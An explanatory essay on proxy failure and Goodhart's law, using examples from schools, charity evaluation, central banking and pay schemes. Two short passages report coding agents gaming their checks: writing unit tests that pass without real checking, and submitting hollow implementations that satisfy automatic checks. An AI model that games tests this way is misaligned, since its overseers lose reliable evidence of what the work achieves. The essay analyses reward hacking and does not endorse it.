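# Proxy failure in philanthropy, forecasting, AI development and policy: how measurable stand-ins replace the goals they were chosen to serve

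## What is proxy failure?

Proxy failure happens when people pursue a measurable quantity in place of the thing they want, and get less of that thing than the measurements lead them to expect. Schools are the usual example. Parents and education ministries want children to learn, but nobody can observe learning directly, so schools set tests, and officials use the scores to compare teachers, rank schools and hand out money. Teachers can then raise the scores in ways that add little to what the children know, such as drilling last year's question formats, and the scores rise more than learning does. Economists, psychologists, ecologists and computer scientists have described this pattern, usually under different names. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) collects about two dozen cases, from central banking to mate choice in peacocks,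 and proposes "proxy failure" as the common term.

The goal is what people want to bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this example, the goal is for children to learn. A proxy is a measurable quantity, here the test score, that people use in place of the goal when they decide, reward or judge. Optimisation pressure is how strongly people select for or reward a high score on the proxy. It grows with the number of options they compare and with the size of the reward that depends on the score. A ministry that picks the top school out of a thousand applies more pressure than one that picks the better of two, and a bonus worth half a teacher's salary applies more than a line in an annual report.

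Pressure alone does no harm if the only way to a higher score is more learning. John and colleagues argue that proxy failure also requires a system complex enough to offer several routes to the proxy. Good teaching raises both learning and scores. Drilling exam technique raises scores but hardly improves learning, while reading a novel that is not on the syllabus may teach students a great deal without raising their scores. Once the score carries a reward, effort shifts towards the drill and away from the novel, and faster if the drill is easy, as it often is. No one has to intend this. A ministry that closed the lowest-scoring schools each year would end up with schools that drill, even if no teacher changed how they taught.

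Suppose, for example, that a teacher has 100 hours in a term. An hour of ordinary teaching adds one unit of learning and one point to the class's score, while an hour of drill adds a fifth of a unit of learning and two points. When nothing is at stake, the teacher spends every hour on ordinary teaching, and the class gains 100 units of learning and 100 points. The ministry then offers a bonus for points, and the teacher moves 50 hours to drill. The class now gains 150 points but only 60 units of learning. An official who reads the scores as before will believe that the class learned 50 per cent more, although it learned 40 per cent less.

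Suppose the same bonus also persuades the teacher to put in 20 extra hours, and only 15 of the 120 go to drill. The class now gains 135 points and 108 units of learning. This is still proxy failure, because the score rose by 35 per cent and learning by only 8, but the children are better off than they would have been without the bonus. John and colleagues modelled the term on "market failure" and use it for a divergence of any size, not only a total collapse. In the worst cases, people end up with less than if they had done nothing. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails. Some residents bred rats for the money, and when the programme ended they released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

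### Why people use proxies at all

The ministry mostly cannot ignore the scores and aim at learning directly. Worthwhile goals tend to be distant, diffuse or disputed, and it has to decide next year's budget now. Whether a school taught a ten-year-old well may only show in how she copes with her work at thirty. What she learned is spread across her reading, arithmetic, patience and curiosity, and her parents, teachers and future employers may well disagree about which of these matters most.

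John and colleagues trace the need for proxies to limits on anyone who tries to steer a complex system. One limit is that people can only reward what they can observe. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), an interview about the paper, co-author Oliver Braganza said that "we can't look into the heads of students". Even a perfect survey of the whole population would not always help. With a full census of Hanoi's rats, the government still would not have known which rat-catcher to pay, and with a flawless national survey of what children know, a ministry still would not know which teacher had taught them.

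Limited foresight is also a problem. To build a test whose scores always tracked learning, its designers would have to anticipate every way teachers might respond to it, and every consequence of each response, under future conditions. People who allocate resources also have to choose between options. If a ministry prefers school A to school B and B to C, it must prefer A to C to be consistent, and an official who ranks all the schools this way has in effect put them on a single scale. Even with attendance figures and inspectors' reports added to the scores, the official has to weigh them all together when there is money for only one school. The weighted total is itself a proxy, though probably a better one. John and colleagues grant that some goals, including social ones, do not allow any consistent ranking. A single number is a poor fit for those goals from the outset.

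The realistic alternative to a test score is usually another proxy, often one that nobody has written down. A head teacher who judges staff by how quiet their classrooms sound from the corridor is using a proxy, and a teacher who loses out by it has little to appeal against. With a test, every child at least answers the same questions, parents can dispute the marking, and a school with a fine reputation but poor results has to explain itself. A proxy doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If the scores identify struggling pupils more reliably than the head's impressions do, the school gains by using them, even if they are sometimes wrong. But the score has to lead to better decisions than the next best alternative after teachers and pupils have adjusted to it. This is hard to establish because the evidence for a test's accuracy usually comes from before they adjust.

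### Three faults that look alike

People complain of "bad metrics" in at least three different situations, and the remedies differ.

A measure may have been inaccurate from the start. A reading test whose passages are all about skiing holidays will partly measure which children have been on one, even if nobody uses the results. Nobody has corrupted the measure, and the remedy is a better test.

A measure may also be sound until someone uses it for control. When test scores had no consequences for teachers, they tracked learning reasonably well. Once a bonus depended on the scores, teachers drilled students for the test, and the same questions became a worse guide to learning. Redesigning the test may help for a while, but teachers will study the new one as well. The well-known "laws" describe this situation.

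In practice, these two can be hard to tell apart. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* examines this problem in categories of government spending. If a measure was in use before anyone attached incentives to it, the figures from before and after are not comparable, because any change mixes a real change with a change in people's reasons for reporting one. If the incentives arrived with the measure, the figures are distorted from the start, with no clean earlier series to compare them to, and the distortion can grow if the stakes rise. For example, a ministry that launches a test and a bonus in the same year may never find out how good the test was.

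In the remaining situation, people lose sight of the goal behind a measure, which can happen even when the measure is accurate. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. School staff, for example, may discuss test scores for so long that they stop asking what the scores were for. If the test is a good one, this may do little harm for years. The harm comes when scores no longer reflect learning and nobody at the school is still paying attention to learning.

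One way to separate the three is to ask what would happen if the ministry abolished the bonus. The skiing test would be as poor as before. The test that teachers had learned to drill for should slowly become a better measure again, because they would lose their reason to drill. The staff who have forgotten about learning would keep chasing points even without the bonus.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

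The best-known statement of the idea came out of British monetary policy. In 1971 the UK authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and the economist Charles Goodhart described the experience of operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). His later first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains the background. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they began to target the growth of the money supply, which they thought they might be able to manage. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

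An oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust had intervened, so some breakdown was to be expected. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, is supposed to have remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Goodhart was struck that the relationships seemed to have failed most badly for the very measures that the banks had chosen as targets. This is suggestive evidence that targeting contributed to the failure. The steadiest of several series is likely to look less steady afterwards, since part of its record was luck, but losing that luck would make it ordinary and would not by itself make it the worst.

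At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart summed this up as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law*, he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more formal argument that people change their behaviour when the rules change, so relationships estimated under the old rules stop holding. Goodhart thinks his remark covers that and a little more, because the authorities also want to claim success, and may change their own conduct or ignore others' manipulation of the figures.

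Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion from quite different material. He probably reached it earlier, since versions of it date from 1969. In 1976 he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it will suffer "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these pessimistic laws and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

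Campbell describes a case in Texarkana, in the southern United States, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for fees that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal had been defined as better scores on that test, and they had delivered those. Campbell held that achievement tests may work well as indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but lose their value when the score becomes the purpose of the teaching. He also used a comparison from Chicago to illustrate his claim that the pressure to corrupt an indicator grows as more decisions depend on it. The city guarded its vote counts much more carefully than its census, yet people there distrusted the vote and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right,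 because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while little had depended on the census until recently.

Marilyn Strathern (1997), an anthropologist at Cambridge, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." She was adapting a line from Hoskin (1996), *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Hoskin treated this as a consequence of the modern practice of holding people to account by numbers. Strathern's paper, *‘Improving ratings’*, is about the auditing of British universities, and its abstract describes audit as having "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". She illustrated the sentence with degree results. The more everyone expects a student to get an upper second, the less an upper second distinguishes one student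 from another. She attributed this to a "new morality of attainment", in which a description of how students do becomes a standard for how they ought to do.

The three statements make different claims, though writers often treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities. The central bank may count the money accurately and still find that the count no longer predicts inflation. This can happen without anyone cheating, and Hood and Piotrowska point out that the word "gaming" does not appear in Goodhart's original formulation. Campbell's claim is a matter of degree, and it is the only one of the three that includes harm to the activity being measured, as when the Texarkana children received worse teaching because of the test. Strathern's is about how well a measure distinguishes between cases, and it says, without allowing for degrees, that a measure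 stops being good when it becomes a target.

That is too strong if taken literally. John and colleagues argue that rewarding a proxy creates pressure for it to diverge from the goal, but that other forces may limit this. For example, grades can inflate while better students still get higher grades than weaker ones.

Each of these claims requires different evidence. Suppose scores in a district rise until nearly every pupil gets top marks. That supports Strathern's point, since the marks no longer separate the pupils, but all of them may have learned a great deal. If scores instead stop predicting how pupils do at university, Goodhart's regularity has collapsed, perhaps because of the drilling or because universities changed their courses. To show that the pupils were worse taught, which is Campbell's claim and the one parents would care about most, someone has to measure learning another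 way, such as with a second test that no teacher had any reason to prepare for. Proxy failure, as defined here, also requires this last kind of evidence, because it is a claim about how much of the goal people end up with.

None of the three wordings explains much about how a proxy replaces its goal, or indicates how large the effect is. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge statistically from its goal. How do these happen, and how does the replacement come about inside the organisations that do the measuring? Some proxies make their users lose a little accuracy, while others leave them worse off than if they had measured nothing, so when is the harm greatest?

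## In what ways does a measure come apart from its goal?

A ministry can use test scores to pick out the highest-scoring schools as they are, or it can change the schools to raise their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, base their classification on this difference between selecting and intervening. Regressional and extremal failure can happen even if the ministry only selects. Causal failure happens when it intervenes, and adversarial failure happens when teachers, or anyone else with their own aims, respond to the measure. They define all four as cases in which optimising the proxy makes its statistical relationship with the goal collapse.

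### Regressional failure: selecting for luck

Any imperfect measure contains some error, and the options with the highest scores tend to be good ones whose scores were also raised by luck. Someone who selects on the score therefore selects for luck as well as quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, because nobody can avoid it while the measure is inexact.

In the simplest model, the measure is the goal plus random noise, and we can calculate how much of a high score is luck. Suppose an evaluator estimates how many lives various charities save per million dollars. Her estimate for a charity is M = G + E, where G is the true figure and E is her error. Across charities of this type, G is normally distributed with mean m and variance V. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) The error is also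 normally distributed, with mean zero and variance N, and is independent of G. Variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance V + N.

The evaluator wants to know what share, k, of an estimate's excess over m she should credit to the charity. Take G and subtract k(M − m). The remainder has mean m, and its covariance with M, which measures how far the two move together, is V − k(V + N). This is zero when k = V/(V + N). In this model zero covariance implies independence, so with that value of k the remainder averages m whatever the estimate was. Adding back the part she subtracted gives:

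expected G, given M = m + [V/(V + N)] × (M − m)

The expected value of the goal is the prior mean (the value expected before seeing the measure) plus a fraction of the measure's excess over that mean. The fraction is the goal variance divided by the total variance. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves the estimate of the goal towards the prior mean.

Suppose the prior mean is 10 lives, the goal variance is 25, the noise variance is 75, and one charity's estimate is 50. The fraction is 25/(25 + 75), or a quarter. The estimate is 40 above the prior mean, and a quarter of 40 is 10, so the expected true value is 20. The charity is probably better than average, but the evaluator should expect 30 fewer lives than she estimated. GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, gives the same rule in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*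 (2011) as an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Here the prior mean gets three times the weight of the estimate, so the average is (3 × 10 + 50)/4, which is also 20.

The expected true value depends a lot on the prior. If the prior mean is 2 instead of 10, it falls from 20 to 14. GiveWell points out that it is unclear whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and that nobody has these averages. The variances may also be wrong. Estimates in this example have a standard deviation of 10, so an estimate of 50 is four standard deviations above the mean, which should happen about once in 30,000 charities. An evaluator who finds one among her first thirty should question her assumptions before trusting the adjusted value of 20.

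Measuring again reveals regressional failure. If the model is right, a second, independent estimate of the same charity will be around 20 on average, because the luck in the first estimate does not carry over. This happens even though the charity has not got worse and nobody has changed their behaviour. Charities with unusually low first estimates will tend to rise for the same reason. An evaluator who can make two independent estimates for every charity can use one to choose charities and the other to forecast their results.

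### The optimizer's curse

The gap between a measure and its goal grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even when every estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average). Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduce the paper's first example, in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. That average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

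The proof compares the chosen option, A, with the truly best option, B, which may be the same one. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, because A was chosen. A's true value is at most as high as B's, because B is the best. So A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. Which option is B does not depend on the estimates, so B's error averages zero, and A's must average zero or more. This holds even if nobody cheats and no single estimate is biased upwards.

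The expected disappointment is largest when the options have equal true values. When they differ, the best option is more often chosen because it is better, and the disappointment shrinks, although more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. Errors that the estimates share also weaken the curse. If an oil company compares several ways to develop the same field and has overestimated how much oil is there, every plan looks too good, but none gains much of an advantage over the others.

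*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the decision may be sound and that the mistake is to believe the winner's estimate. This is right when all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, because shrinkage then lowers every high estimate by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. When some estimates are noisier than others, the choice can also be wrong. Suppose a second charity has an estimate of only 34, but its noise variance is 25 because researchers have studied it more closely. Its fraction is a half and its expected true value is 22, so it is a better choice than the charity that scored 50.

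In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a larger version with 15 well-studied interventions and 15 speculative ones. The true effects had the same spread in both groups, but the errors in the speculative group were four times as large. A speculative intervention had the highest estimate in 93 per cent of runs, and choosing by the raw estimates was wrong in about 70 per cent. A donor who ignored the speculative group and chose the best-looking well-studied intervention saved nearly twice as many lives. Choosing by the estimates after shrinkage was correct in about 75 per cent of runs.

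Someone who builds a simulation knows how much the true effects and the errors vary. A real evaluator sees only the two combined, as titotal concedes, and a bad correction can add errors. There is some evidence that corrections can work despite this uncertainty. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

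A higher estimate can even be a worse sign than a lower one. GiveWell considers claims whose likely error is as large as the claim itself. With a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 shrinks to about 0.01, so the larger claim deserves less weight. Something similar happens in the pop charts, where early luck brings airplay, which brings more sales. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard Hot 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. A record label that signs whoever is at number one is therefore paying for a good deal of luck, and could do better by signing an act that peaked somewhat lower.

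### Extremal failure: leaving the observed range

Even when luck plays no part, a proxy can fail if people rely on it beyond the range they have observed. Suppose the schools in a city set between zero and two hours of homework a night, and pupils learn more at the schools that set more. One hour adds 9 units of learning and two hours add 16. Parents conclude that an hour is worth about 8 units, and they look for the school that sets the most. This works in their own city, but then they find a boarding school elsewhere that sets eight hours, which by their rule should add 64 units. Each extra hour actually helps less than the one before, and beyond five hours more homework reduces learning. If the units gained equal ten times the hours minus the square of the hours, eight hours add 16 units, the same as two hours.

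The parents counted the hours correctly and changed nothing at the school. Their rule was roughly right in the range where they had learned it because the squared term was small there (1 unit at one hour, 4 at two), but at eight hours that term is 64 units. Manheim and Garrabrant call this version of extremal failure model insufficiency. In the version they call a change in regime, the relationship itself changes past some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. An engineer who predicts storm damage from the readings will then do well in ordinary gales but badly underestimate the damage from the strongest storms, even if her formula was correct for every storm she had studied.

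Repeating the measurement does not reveal this, because the boarding school will set eight hours again next year and the gauge will read low again in the next hurricane. Someone has to observe the goal itself in the extreme cases, for example by testing the boarding school's pupils or surveying the wreckage, and compare the result with what the old relationship predicts. Extreme cases are rare until people start looking for them, so the evidence is usually available only after the selection has begun.

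*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, for general-purpose AI systems, nobody can tell in advance when a proxy will fail. Designers would need to know how far the proxy can diverge from human preferences in extreme cases, and they cannot observe this. The claim does not hold for every proxy. The makers of a wind gauge, for example, can test it in a wind tunnel and state the speed at which it stops being reliable. The argument is most persuasive for goals that nobody can check independently, which include many of the goals for which people most need a proxy.

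### Causal failure: acting on a symptom

A doctor uses a thermometer to track an infection. The infection causes the fever, and the fever raises the reading, so in untreated patients a falling temperature suggests that the infection is clearing. If she gives a patient a drug that lowers the temperature without treating the infection, she has intervened on what Manheim and Garrabrant call an intermediary, a link in the causal chain from the goal to the measure. Cooling the thermometer would instead manipulate the measure directly, as a teacher does by changing pupils' grades. In both cases the proxy improves but the goal does not, and her colleagues can no longer judge from the chart how ill the patient is.

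*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example from AI systems that write software. Unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should. Code with many tests tends to be more reliable, largely because careful developers write both the tests and the good code. A language model told to add tests can produce ones that pass without any of the care that made tests a sign of reliable code.

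Sometimes an intervention acts on a cause that the proxy and the goal share. Suppose pupils sit two tests, and the scores are correlated partly because some pupils are better at sitting exams. If a teacher trains everyone in exam technique, scores on both tests may rise, but the pupils will differ less in technique, so one score will predict the other less well. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the overall outcome need not be worse than without the training. But more of the same training will achieve less.

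People can cause this kind of failure even if their information is correct at the start. A company may have an accurate map of wind speeds and build windmills wherever the wind is strongest. If it builds enough of them in one area, the windmills change the wind, and the map is no longer accurate.

The best way to find out whether the drug speeds recovery from the infection is for the doctor to give it to half of her patients, chosen at random, and compare their recovery times with those of the rest. A correlation between temperature and illness among untreated patients can't show this, however strong it is, because nobody intervened to lower those patients' temperatures. A hospital can still use the correlation to select which untreated patients its doctors see first, since those with the highest temperatures will tend to be the sickest.

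### Adversarial failure: other people respond

Suppose a ministry chooses textbooks by pupils' ratings, which depend on how well a book teaches and how attractive its pictures are. A publisher that has agreed to promote a soft drink works out that the ministry will select books with attractive pictures, so it puts the advertisements in the books with the best ones. The ministry picks the top-rated books, and the advertisements reach the classroom. The publisher has exploited the fact that pictures raise ratings without improving the teaching, even though the ministry never paid for high ratings and the publisher never falsified any.

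Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial misalignment and consider it the closest of their categories to Campbell's law. In their model, the regulator's measure is the regulator's goal plus some other factor, and the agent ties its own goal to that factor. The agent's strategy may be useless to it across all cases and help only among those that the regulator selects. Filling unpopular books with advertisements benefits the publisher only when the ministry buys those books.

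When the regulator rewards the measure, the agent has a much more direct reason to respond. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a "supposed" bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. The rat-tail bounty in Hanoi worked the same way. Officials had assumed that the number of tails depended on how many wild rats people caught. People could also produce tails by breeding rats, but hardly anyone had done so before the bounty gave them a reason to.

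Varying what people know about a measure can help detect adversarial failure. If pupils do well on the test their teachers expected but poorly on a surprise test of the same material, the teachers have probably been preparing them for the expected test. A rise in scores after the ministry announces a bonus is weaker evidence, because the teachers may have started to teach better. Teachers will come to expect the surprise test if the ministry uses it every year.

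### Cases that fit more than one kind

The organisation theorist James March modelled many firms competing for the highest performance, where each firm's result depends partly on chance. Liu and Tsay explain that as the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. Weak firms therefore have a reason to take risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

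Suppose an investor compares 100 funds by last year's return. Fifty are careful funds that earn 10 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the other fifty are reckless funds that earn 5 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best careful fund will typically show a return of about 21 per cent, and the best reckless one about 50. An investor who picks the top fund will almost certainly pick a reckless one, and can expect to earn 5 per cent next year.

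This is regressional failure, because the investor has selected for noise. It is also adversarial failure if the weak funds took on the noise to rank first. It can be both because, on Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the kinds often occur together and an agent can cause any of the other three. "Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how the relationship between measure and goal breaks, while "adversarial" adds that someone else had a motive to break it.

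The choice of label matters in practice. If the funds merely differ in riskiness, the investor can discount each return according to how noisy it is, and the careful funds will rank higher. If the reckless funds' managers are trying to get their funds chosen, they will also try to make them look careful, for instance by holding assets that lose money rarely but disastrously. Her measure of riskiness then becomes another proxy that the managers have a reason to game.

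Other writers define these kinds of failure differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* defines regressional failure as a correlation that holds in training and weakens under optimisation pressure. Its example is an AI agent that makes code unmaintainable when pressed to make it fast, which looks more like extremal failure under the original definitions. The paper also classes as extremal 2,243 recorded runs in which hollow implementations satisfied the automatic check, although these could equally be described as agents manipulating the measure. Counts of each kind of failure are hard to compare unless they use the same definitions.

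### What the classification leaves out

The four kinds do not indicate how much harm to expect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) says that the classification separates the cases but does not fully formalise the problem, and proposes sorting Goodhart effects by strength instead. Even within the regressional model, the strength of the effect varies widely. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed error produces only a weak effect, whereas sufficiently heavy-tailed error can make the goal fall as the measure rises among the top scores.

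A measure may also leave out something that people care about. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that when a proxy omits a feature that matters to the goal, an optimiser may sacrifice much of that feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. For example, a school might abolish music lessons to raise its mathematics scores by a point. The test can remain an excellent measure of mathematics, so a ministry that looked only for errors in the test would find nothing wrong. Under the classification, this could be an extremal failure if losses of music were small in the range observed earlier, but that label would not help anyone notice that the measure omits music.

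Manheim and Garrabrant define their effects by the collapse of a statistical relationship, which does not determine how much of the goal people achieve. The regulator in their models may misread a measure or let others exploit it, but she always wants the goal, whereas people in real organisations sometimes come to want a high score for its own sake.

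## How does a measure take the goal's place inside an organisation?

A school system may end up working for test scores even if everyone in it wants children to learn. Bonuses, habits of thought and the closure of low-scoring schools can each cause this. It can also happen when the person who sets a school's budget sees only its score.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of how bonuses let a measure replace the goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when she can measure only some of them. In earlier models of a single task, the main drawback of a bonus was that a noisy measure made the worker's income uncertain. With several tasks, a bonus also changes how the worker divides his attention. One of their examples was the dispute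 over paying teachers by test results, which opponents feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between a task that his employer can measure and one that she cannot. He spends a hours on the measured task and b on the other. He cares about the work as well as the money, and he chooses the split that maximises

(bonus × a) + 8(ln a + ln b)

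Because of the logarithms, each further hour on a task gives him less satisfaction than the one before. An extra hour on the measured task is worth about 8/a to him plus the bonus, and an extra hour on the other is worth about 8/b. He moves time between the tasks until these values are equal. Without a bonus, he spends five hours on each, but a bonus of 3 per hour moves him to eight hours on the measured task and two on the other, where an extra hour on either is worth 4.

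If the goal is a × b, so that neither task is much use without the other, the bonus raises the measure by 60 per cent, from 5 to 8, but lowers the goal from 25 to 16. This happens without any cheating or slacking, since the worker still works ten hours and really does spend eight of them on the task the employer counts.

A small bonus does much less harm. A bonus of 0.32 moves half an hour to the measured task and lowers the goal by 1 per cent, whereas the bonus of 3, about nine times as large, lowers it by 36 per cent. No bonus can help here, because the worker was already dividing his time in the best way. If the goal were a × a × b instead, the best split would be six hours and forty minutes on the measured task, and a bonus of 1.2 would produce it. Even the bonus of 3 would then be slightly better than none, giving 128 instead of 125. The case against a bonus therefore depends on how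 well people would divide their time without one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general rule for the bonus that maximises the combined gain of employer and worker. When the second task is impossible to measure, the worker does some of each and he does not mind risk, it comes to

best bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The remaining term, d, is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. In the ten-hour example, d is 1 because the hours are fixed, and B₁ and B₂ are equal at five hours each, so the best bonus is zero. If B₁ is 5, B₂ is 4 and d is a half, the best bonus is 3. If the two tasks help each other, as they might for a teacher who finds it easier to teach reasoning once she has taught the basics well, d is negative and the best bonus is more than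 B₁. When the worker does mind risk, noise in the measure lowers the best bonus.

The model's most extreme result concerns a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and without some of that care the job is worth nothing to her. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder likes working up to a point and has no preference between tasks. On a fixed fee, he works up to that point and is willing to divide his effort as she asks. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so he spends none on care. A penalty for punctuality would also fail, because he would ignore the deadline and work less. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if she can measure punctuality perfectly. The result is this extreme only because the builder doesn't mind how he divides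 his time, unlike the worker in the ten-hour example, who keeps two hours for the unmeasured task even when it costs him money.

The model fits some otherwise puzzling facts about pay. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus on sales or profit. A manager on commission who let the restaurant run down to save money would damage the company's business rather than his own, so the company has a reason to keep his incentives weak. A franchisee who did the same would bear the damage herself.

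Other explanations may also fit. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that home-building contracts may lack bonuses for punctuality because owners keep changing the design. John and colleagues observe that economists tend to treat a practice's existence in real firms as evidence that it is optimal, which assumes that competition has already removed the bad practices. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) cites more direct evidence. In a 1998 study by Drago and a co-author, Australian workers, most of them in manufacturing, helped their colleagues less when promotion depended on individual performance.

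Sometimes the measured task has no value. John and colleagues recount that Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke, and that some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The typists presumably knew that they were not producing letters, but managers can lose sight of the strategy behind a measure without noticing. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied this in *Lost in Translation* and coined the term surrogation for it. They explain it by attribute substitution, a mental shortcut in which people unknowingly answer an easier question in place of a hard one. A manager who wonders whether her customers are satisfied cannot find out directly, but she can easily recall last month's survey score and may take it as her answer.

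In two experiments, Choi and colleagues varied how they paid people for managerial decisions. Surrogation was most common when pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and less common when it depended on several. Participants still favoured the measure after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when favouring it meant giving up money, which suggests that they were not only pursuing pay. In a 2013 follow-up, the same team found that managers surrogated less if they had helped to select the strategy. Only taking part in the discussion did not have the same effect.

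Later work suggests that surrogation does not require pay. Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams reported in 2021 that managers surrogated on a measure merely because they had received it, even when the researchers told them it counted no more towards their pay than other measures did. Pay may still make surrogation worse by changing what people believe. In experiments that Jeremiah Bentley published in 2019, people first distorted their decisions to earn a bonus and then came to believe the measure drove the outcome. He suspects they wanted their beliefs to match their behaviour, since the effect was larger among people with a strong preference for consistency. Letting participants explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the surrogation.

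These experiments extend the 2012 finding rather than repeat it, and Tayler co-wrote several of them, so an exact replication by an unconnected team would be valuable. It is also unclear how much harm surrogation does in working firms. In an exploratory field study of 27 managers, Reinking and colleagues found that executives sometimes want surrogation, and design dashboards (screens of key figures) so that the managers below them will treat the figures as the strategy. Managers who thought the figures matched the strategy also thought performance had improved. But a manager who has confused the two will judge performance by the figures, so her opinion is weak evidence of whether the strategy is working.

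In a real scandal, surrogation and ordinary self-interest can be hard to separate. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. John and colleagues attribute this to excessive incentives for "cross-selling", which means selling more products to existing customers. Tayler and Michael Harris argued in 2019 that management had let the cross-selling figure replace its strategy of building long-term relationships. Each explanation may be true of different people. A clerk who secretly opens an account for a customer can hardly believe she is building a relationship, but an executive who sees only the totals could.

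### When people adopt the measure as their own

Surrogation is a mistake, but people can also take on a measure knowingly. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes two friends of a relative who wore step counters on a long European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily total. Nguyen doubts they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

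He calls this value capture. It begins when someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing, is in a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often as a number. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says it happens when "the simplified version takes over". The person must also adopt that version without adapting it to their own life. Someone who counts steps to get healthier, and stops after three months because her knees hurt, still puts her health ahead of the step count.

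Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*, which he draws from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or service to nearby poor communities, and applicants had to think about which kind of education they wanted. Afterwards, a school that kept to a mission outside the formula fell in the rankings and lost applicants and donations, and most schools gave in to this pressure. Nguyen attributes the schools' behaviour to incentives, since administrators may have still valued the old mission while working to improve their school's rank. He thinks most applicants were captured, because they seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake.

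The evidence about the applicants comes from their online discussions, which don't clearly show their motives. Employers also care about rankings, so an applicant who wants only a good job has reason to talk mostly about rankings. Nguyen accepts that some applicants did so for this reason.

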